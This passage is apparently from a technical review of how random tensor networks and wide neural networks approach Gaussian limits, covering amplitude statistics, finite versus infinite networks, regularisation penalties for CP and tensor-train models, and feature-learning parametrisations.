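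Lami, De Nardis and Turkeshi (2024), in *Anticoncentration and state design of random tensor networks*, calculate all the moments of a single amplitude $\psi_x$ exactly. With an independent random unitary matrix at each step and $\chi=d^r$, their formula is equivalent to

$$E|\psi_x|^{2k} = \left[\frac{(\chi+1)\cdots(\chi+k-1)}{d\,(d\chi+1)\cdots(d\chi+k-1)}\right]^{N-r-1} \frac{k!}{d\chi(d\chi+1)\cdots(d\chi+k-1)} .$$

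For a completely random state, the amplitudes are close to complex Gaussians, and $w=d^N|\psi_x|^2$ has density close to $e^{-w}$. Physicists call this the Porter–Thomas distribution. For a large bond dimension, Lami and colleagues show that the $k$-th moment of $w$ exceeds its Porter–Thomas value by a factor of about

$$\left(1+\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,\frac{d-1}{d\chi}\right)^N .$$

The correction therefore depends on $N/\chi$, the number of sites divided by the bond dimension. If this ratio stays fixed, the factor tends to the $k$-th moment of a log-normal variable, so they conclude that $w$ is a Porter–Thomas variable times an independent log-normal one.

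As with neural networks, matching moments does not quite prove this, but the exact formula lets us complete the proof. The bracket is the $k$-th moment of the share of a random unit vector's squared length that lies in $\chi$ of its $d\chi$ coordinates, and the last fraction is the corresponding moment for one coordinate. Since $|\psi_x|^2$ lies between 0 and 1, its moments determine its distribution, so it has the same distribution as a product of independent shares of these two kinds. The central limit theorem then applies to the sum of their logarithms, as it does for $\log V$.

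For qubits ($d=2$), the logarithm of the log-normal factor has variance $N/(2\chi)$, compared with $2D/R$ for a tensor train with real Gaussian cores. The coefficient is smaller because complex amplitudes fluctuate less than real ones and because a unitary matrix preserves total length.

Lami and colleagues compared the predicted distribution with histograms of about 50,000 random states of 32 qubits and reported excellent agreement, even when $\chi$ was not much larger than $N$. The limit formula is less accurate for moments at this size. At $\chi=32$, it gives a second moment of $w$ that is 1.65 times the Porter–Thomas value, while the exact formula gives 1.46 times. The exact product has only 26 fluctuating factors before the last one, because the final six sites form a single random vector.

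### Overlaps between two random states

The squared overlap of two independent random states, $|\langle\psi|\psi'\rangle|^2$, approaches its Porter–Thomas distribution at a much smaller bond dimension $\chi$ than a single amplitude does. In the numerical calculations of Lami and colleagues, the corrections fell as $N/\chi^2$, so $\chi$ only has to be well above $\sqrt N$. For $N=10{,}000$ qubits and $\chi=1{,}000$, their formulas give a second moment of $w$ that is about 150 times the Porter–Thomas value for a single amplitude, but only 0.6 per cent above it for the overlap.

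For Gaussian cores, the random cuts used earlier explain the difference. Each link of a chain is cut with probability $1/\chi$. A single amplitude is the overlap with a fixed product state, which is already separate at every link, so one cut splits the amplitude into two independent factors. The overlap of two random chains splits only if both are cut at the same link, which happens with probability $1/\chi^2$ at any given link. If only one chain is cut, the other still joins the two sides, and the overlap stays close to Gaussian when the pieces are large. Cuts at nearby but different links also contribute, with an effect that falls exponentially with the distance between them. Summing over all links gives a correction of order $N/\chi^2$.

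Lami and colleagues offer another intuition based on quantum circuits. The overlap of two circuit states is an amplitude of a circuit twice as deep. Since the bond dimension $\chi$ grows exponentially with depth, doubling the depth squares it to $\chi^2$.

They also studied two-dimensional tensor networks on square grids with side lengths from 3 to 7. Single amplitudes approached Porter–Thomas behaviour once $\chi$ was well above the side length, which is again $\sqrt N$. In the later paper *Quantum State Design and Emergent Confinement Mechanism in Measured Tensor Network States* (2025), Lami, De Luca and colleagues measure part of a random matrix product state and find clear deviations from Porter–Thomas statistics in the rest.

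The limit also depends on which random unitary matrices generate the state. In *Anticoncentration in Clifford Circuits and Beyond*, Magni, Christopoulos and colleagues (2025) use Clifford matrices, which form a finite set. A bond dimension that grows polynomially with the number of sites is again enough to reach a limiting distribution, but this one is discrete. For qubits, the first three moments of $w$ agree with Porter–Thomas in the limit of many sites, but the fourth is 30 instead of 24. A check based on the second moment of $w$, which corresponds to the fourth moment of the amplitude, would therefore miss the difference.

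## What the Gaussian limit implies for learning from data

In the Gaussian limit, a random-weight model becomes Gaussian process regression. The closed formulas for the predictive mean and variance are then exact, and no weights need to be trained or sampled. But the data can no longer change the kernel, and observing one output of a standard network no longer helps predict the others. Whether infinite models therefore predict worse than finite ones depends on the task, the architecture and the training method.

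### The cost of exact prediction

Besides the $N^3$ computing time noted earlier, exact prediction from $N$ training points needs memory of order $N^2$. Computing the kernel can also be slow. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) uses CIFAR-10, a data set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. For a convolutional network with pooling, computing the kernel meant comparing every pixel position in every image with every other, which took about 1,200 hours on graphics processors.

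If the kernel has only $F$ features, working with the feature weights takes time of order $NF^2 + F^3$, which is faster when $N$ is much larger than $F$. But for a product kernel, $F = M^D$, which is often far too large. CP and tensor-train models of finite rank avoid both computations, but their posteriors have no closed form.

### Why the data cannot change the kernel

The predictive mean is a weighted sum of the functions $k(\cdot, x_i)$, one for each training input. The targets determine the weights but not the functions, and they do not affect the predictive variance. If only one of ten input variables matters, the kernel still compares inputs on all ten unless the modeller changes its parameters.

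In a finite network with Gaussian output weights, the output is Gaussian given the hidden layers, with a random covariance matrix $S$. Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(S \mid \mathbf t) \propto p(S)\, p(\mathbf t \mid S),$$

so the data favour hidden layers whose covariance suits the targets. As the width grows, the prior $p(S)$ concentrates on the limiting kernel matrix $K$, and for a fixed data set the posterior does too. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* shows that at infinite width the posterior distribution of the last hidden layer equals its prior.

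A linear network with $H$ hidden units and $Y$ outputs shows how quickly this happens. At one input, the outputs are independent Gaussians given the hidden layer, with a common variance $V$ that is the average of $H$ squared standard Gaussians. Suppose we observe all $Y$ outputs without noise and their mean square is $s$. Multiplying the prior density of $V$ by the likelihood shows that, for large $H$ and $Y$, the posterior concentrates near the positive solution of

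$$H V^2 - (H-Y)V - Ys = 0 .$$

The prior expects $V = 1$. If the data have $s = 4$, the posterior gives the following values.

| Hidden units per output, $H/Y$ | Posterior value of $V$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.26 |
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.03 |

*Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) finds the same dependence on width and number of outputs for whole kernel matrices in deep linear networks.

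### The argument that infinite networks are worse

Neal objected that in the Gaussian limit each hidden unit contributes a negligible amount, so no unit can represent a feature of the data. Practitioners often train a network on a large data set and reuse its last hidden layer for a task with few examples. Aitchison similarly argues that an infinite Bayesian network gains nothing from this, because its last layer has the same kernel before and after training on the first task.

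Aitchison tested the argument on linear networks with 20 training inputs, four input variables and ten outputs. Narrow random networks generated the targets. In one test, the generating network's inputs were multiplied by 100, and in another, all but the first variable were set to zero. The fitted networks received the original inputs in both. Predictions were best at a small finite width and worsened as the width grew further, but the tests favour narrow models because narrow networks generated the targets.

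Aitchison also trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The correlation between its kernel and that of the corresponding infinite network was about 0.5 in the first block of layers and fell almost to zero in the last. In the later layers, the trained kernel resembled one that groups images by their labels. But gradient descent finds a single setting of the weights, and Aitchison shows that the most probable weights of a linear network change the kernel at every width. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the full Bayesian posterior of such a network.

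Other limits allow learning. The limiting kernel stays random with fixed bottlenecks or suitable dependent weights. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* proves that the posterior output is then a mixture of Gaussians, in which the data change the probability of each kernel. The amount of data can also grow with the network. According to *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), a width proportional to the number of training points allows limited feature learning, equivalent to tuning a kernel method well. More substantial learning is possible when the number of training points is comparable to the number of weights.

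Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, divide the outputs by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width, and multiply the squared-error loss by $n$. This is equivalent to keeping the original outputs and unit noise while multiplying the targets $\mathbf y$ by $\sqrt n$. Typical draws from the prior cannot reach such large targets, so the posterior concentrates on the least improbable way of fitting them. It selects the kernel matrix $\kappa$ on the training inputs that minimises

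$$I(\kappa) + \tfrac12\, \mathbf y^\top(\kappa + \mathrm{Id})^{-1}\mathbf y,$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix and $I(\kappa)$ measures how improbable $\kappa$ is under the prior. The selected kernel differs from the limiting one whenever the targets are not all zero. In the linear example with one output and $y=2$, it has variance 1.9 instead of 1. For a fixed data set with ordinary targets, the kernel still stops changing as the width grows.

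### Finite and infinite networks in experiments

On CIFAR-10, whether infinite networks are more accurate than finite ones depends on the architecture. Lee and colleagues compared infinite ReLU networks with finite fully connected networks of three layers of 2,048 units and finite convolutional networks of eight layers of 512 channels. In the baseline, which used a small learning rate and no regularisation, the infinite networks were more accurate, except for convolutional networks with pooling.

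Larger learning rates, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and early stopping did not make finite fully connected networks as accurate as infinite ones. Averaging the predictions of several trained networks did, which suggests that the finite networks were worse mainly because their predictions varied with the initial weights. Finite convolutional networks without pooling outperformed the infinite ones when training combined weight decay with early stopping, which improved accuracy by 10 to 15 per cent over weight decay alone. Averages of finite networks with pooling clearly outperformed the best kernels.

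Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared networks with their tangent kernels. A tangent kernel takes two inputs and gives the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights at those inputs. With the usual weight scale, regression with this kernel describes an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent. On staircase functions, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, where each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable, the finite networks' errors were orders of magnitude smaller than the kernels' beyond about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel performed about as well as a wide residual network only up to about 10,000 examples.

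These differences fit the explanation in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) that an adapting kernel can greatly reduce the data needed when the initial kernel suits the task poorly. Proofs for several shallow models show that finite networks do better. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) calls the Gaussian-process limit an "uncontrolled approximation" for most realistic cases.

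But a large change in the kernel is not evidence of useful learning. Göring and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels, from which no network can learn to classify new images. The tangent kernel changed about as much as it did with the true labels.

### Predictions from CP and tensor-train models

In their 2024 preprint, Wesel and Batselier compared finite-rank tensor models with the limiting Gaussian process on two small data sets. One has 308 measurements of yacht hulls, with six input variables, and the other has 768 measurements of the energy needs of buildings, with eight input variables. They trained on 70 per cent of each data set and tested on the rest. They chose the noise variance and the kernel by fitting the Gaussian process, then kept these settings for the tensor models and sampled from the tensor models' posteriors. For each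 model, they ran four chains of 2,000 samples and discarded the first 1,000 samples of each chain.

The test errors of both tensor models approached those of the Gaussian process as the number of parameters grew. On the yacht data, the finite models predicted better than the Gaussian process, as finite networks had in Matthews and colleagues' experiments. The tensor train behaved more like the Gaussian process than the CP model did, and predicted less accurately than the CP model. Wesel and Batselier attribute this to the Gaussian process underfitting the data. On the energy data, both tensor models performed about as well as the Gaussian process at every rank above 1.

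The test errors were probably similar because the 538 training points were enough to make the predictions similar despite very different priors. Similar errors do not show that the priors were close to Gaussian. With eight variables and rank 2, the earlier formulas give an excess kurtosis of 3,279 for the CP model and 381 for the tensor train.

### Penalising the cores or the whole tensor

Sampling a posterior is slow, so most users of tensor models look for a single good setting of the weights. They minimise the squared error divided by the noise variance, plus a penalty equal, up to a constant, to minus twice the logarithm of the prior density. Wesel and Batselier study two such penalties in the 2025 version of their paper.

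The first comes from the independent priors in their limit theorem. If each column $a^{(d)}_r$ of a CP core is Gaussian with covariance $R^{-1/D}\Lambda^{(d)}$, it contributes $R^{1/D}\,a_r^{(d)\top}(\Lambda^{(d)})^{-1}a_r^{(d)}$ to the penalty. Adding up all the columns gives

$$\Omega_{\text{core}} = R^{1/D}\sum_{d=1}^D \left\|(\Lambda^{(d)})^{-1/2}A^{(d)}\right\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. With $\Lambda^{(d)} = I$, this is $R^{1/D}$ times the sum of the squared core norms.

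The second penalty uses the Gaussian prior on the full weight tensor and treats the CP form only as a restriction on which tensors are allowed. For a CP tensor it equals

$$\Omega_{\text{whole}} = \sum_{r,s=1}^R\;\prod_{d=1}^D a_r^{(d)\top}(\Lambda^{(d)})^{-1}a_s^{(d)} .$$

The formula that Wesel and Batselier print squares each product before summing, which at rank 1 gives the square of the correct value.

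The core-wise penalty grows much more slowly with the norm of the weight tensor than the whole-tensor penalty does. Take rank 1 and $\Lambda^{(d)} = I$. For a weight tensor of norm $c$, the whole-tensor penalty is $c^2$. The core-wise penalty is smallest when all cores have the same norm $c^{1/D}$, and is then $Dc^{2/D}$. For $c = 100$ and $D = 8$, the penalties are 10,000 and about 25, so the core-wise penalty lets a model fit the data much more closely.

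Wesel and Batselier state that the core-wise estimate approaches the Gaussian process's posterior mean as the rank grows. A model with two cores and a single constant feature shows that this is wrong. Its only weight is $W = \sum_r a_rb_r$, and the smallest core-wise penalty for a given $W$ is $2\sqrt R\,|W|$. If we observe $W$ once, with value 3 and noise variance 1, minimising $(3-W)^2 + 2\sqrt R\,|W|$ gives

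$$W = \max(0,\; 3-\sqrt R).$$

The estimate is 2 at rank 1, 1 at rank 4, and 0 from rank 9 onwards. The whole-tensor penalty gives 1.5 at every rank, which matches the Gaussian process's posterior mean. The same failure occurs with any number of cores $D \ge 2$. With $\Lambda^{(d)}=I$, the core-wise penalty of a weight tensor $W$ is at least $D R^{1/D}\|W\|_F^{2/D}$, so for a fixed data set the best estimate is exactly zero once the rank is large enough.

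The central limit theorem describes averages over random weights, and the single most probable setting of the weights may not resemble those averages. Most of the posterior probability lies in the many settings of the cores that give values of $W$ near 1.5, but each of these has a lower density than the setting where all weights are zero.

Wesel and Batselier added data sets on aerofoil noise and concrete strength, with 1,503 and 1,030 points. They fitted the cores by alternating least squares, which solves for one core at a time while holding the others fixed. With the whole-tensor penalty, test errors approached those of the Gaussian process's posterior mean while the model still had far fewer parameters than there were data points. With the core-wise penalty, test errors were lower on three data sets, and the model overfitted the concrete data.

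These models were too small to test the large-rank limit. With about 800 parameters and eight variables, a CP model has rank 10, and $R^{1/D}$ is only 1.33. Wesel and Batselier also chose the regularisation strength for the Gaussian process and reused it for both penalties. Part of the improvement may therefore come from weaker regularisation, and measuring the benefit of the core-wise penalty itself would require tuning the strength separately for each penalty.

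### Networks trained by gradient descent

A wide network can stay close to a Gaussian process during training if its weights barely move. The output is then approximately linear in the changes to the weights:

$$f(x;\theta_t) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_0).$$

Let $T$ be the limiting tangent kernel, $X$ the training inputs and $\mathbf y$ the targets. After long training on the squared error, the linearised network outputs

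$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - T(x,X)\,T(X,X)^{-1}\left(f_0(X)-\mathbf y\right).$$

Since the initial function $f_0$ is a Gaussian process in the limit, so is $f_\infty$. If $T$ is a multiple of the prior kernel $k$, as it is when only the output weights are trained, $f_\infty$ is a draw from the noise-free Bayesian posterior. Training all the layers of a nonlinear network generally gives a different Gaussian process.

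Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound the distance between a trained network with one hidden layer of width $n$ and its Gaussian limit. At a fixed training time and test input, the Wasserstein-2 distance is at most of order $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$. This is weaker than Trevisan's bound of $1/n$ before training, and Mosig García and colleagues expect that a better proof could improve it. Their theorem assumes Gaussian initial weights, a positive definite tangent kernel on the training inputs, and a bounded activation function with a bounded, Lipschitz derivative, which allows tanh but not ReLU.

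They also state that the training time $t$ may grow as any power of the width $n$. Their proof does not fully support this. Their bound for the linearised network contains a term of order $t^2/n$ that the main theorem omits, so the argument as written requires $t$ to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$. They tested the theorem by training 10,000 sigmoid networks on a single point at each of several widths from 2 to 256, and the distance decreased as the width grew.

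For tensor trains, Guo and Draper prove that the change in the cores during training vanishes as the ranks grow one after another, provided the accumulated training error stays bounded. With $\Lambda^{(d)} = I$ and suitably scaled learning rates, the tangent kernel is $D$ times the product kernel, since each of the $D$ cores contributes one copy. Long training therefore gives a draw from the noise-free posterior of the same Gaussian process. This requires an invertible kernel matrix, and the matrix cannot be invertible with more than $M^D$ training points, although Guo and Draper claim that the tangent kernel is always positive definite.

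### Weight scales that keep features changing

The factor $n^{-1/2}$ that produces a Gaussian process also keeps the hidden units of a wide network almost fixed during training. In the network $f(x) = n^{-1/2}\sum_j v_j\varphi(w_jx)$, the gradient with respect to each $w_j$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$, so one training step at a constant learning rate moves $w_j$ by the same order. The output still changes by order 1 because the small changes in all $n$ units add up. At the mean-field scale, where the factor is $1/n$ and the learning rate is proportional to $n$, each unit moves by order 1.

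| | Gaussian-process scale | Mean-field scale |
|---|---|---|
| Factor before the sum | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1}$ |
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to $n$ |
| Initial function in the limit | Gaussian process | zero |
| Change in each $w_j$ | order $n^{-1/2}$ | order 1 |
| Change in the output | order 1 | order 1 |

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, prove a general version for deeper networks. They scale the weights and the learning rate by powers of the width, and consider every choice of powers for which training neither diverges nor leaves the function unchanged. If the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows, then in the limit either the last hidden layer changes or training follows a fixed kernel, but never both. When the hidden layer changes, the initial function is zero in the limit, so none of these choices gives both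 a non-zero Gaussian process at the start and features that change during training.

The maximal update parametrisation lets every layer change as much as possible without instability. The hidden weights keep their usual standard deviation of order $n^{-1/2}$, but the output weights have standard deviation of order $1/n$. With one hidden layer, this is equivalent to the mean-field scale. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that this parametrisation is the only stable one in its family that meets a condition on the size of the weights and their updates in every layer.

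Yang and Hu tested infinite networks of this kind on learning word vectors and on recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. The infinite networks outperformed both the tangent kernels and finite networks, and the finite networks came closer to their performance as width grew. Infinite width therefore does not by itself prevent feature learning. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) adds that even at the Gaussian-process scale, tiny changes in many units can together fit complex functions, so "no feature learning" refers to individual units.

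### Bayesian tensor models of finite rank

Bayesian methods can also keep the rank finite and let the data determine which terms matter. Kilic and Batselier (2025), in *Interpretable Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines with Automatic Rank and Feature Selection*, give the CP weights Gaussian priors with unknown variances:

$$A^{(d)}_{mr} \sim N\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\lambda_r\,\mu^{(d)}_m}\right).$$

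All cores share the parameter $\lambda_r$, so a large value shrinks the whole $r$-th term towards zero. A large $\mu^{(d)}_m$ does the same for feature $m$ of variable $d$. Both have gamma priors, and the model estimates them along with the weights. The user therefore does not need to search separately for the rank and the number of features, and can see which features affect the predictions.

The exact posterior is intractable, so Kilic and Batselier approximate it by a product of independent distributions, one for each core and each group of variance parameters. Updating one core at a time resembles alternating least squares and takes time of the same order, $N(MR)^2 + D(MR)^3$, but also gives uncertainty estimates. They report better predictions and uncertainty estimates than competing methods on synthetic and real data. They say earlier tensor methods captured uncertainty less well because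 they restricted the covariance more.

The approximation ignores posterior dependence between cores. For example, reversing the sign of the same column in two cores leaves the function unchanged, so the exact posterior gives both versions equal probability. An approximation with independent cores cannot represent this dependence and usually concentrates on one version. This does not harm the predictions, but ignoring other dependence between the cores can make the uncertainty estimates too small.

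Increasing the rank does not generally turn this prior into a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. Given the feature parameters, the variance of the $r$-th term is proportional to $\lambda_r^{-D}$, which has a finite mean only if the shape parameter of the gamma prior exceeds $D$. Even then, all terms share the random feature parameters $\mu^{(d)}_m$, so with the usual scaling the limit is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels. Conditioning on data can still change the weights of these kernels.
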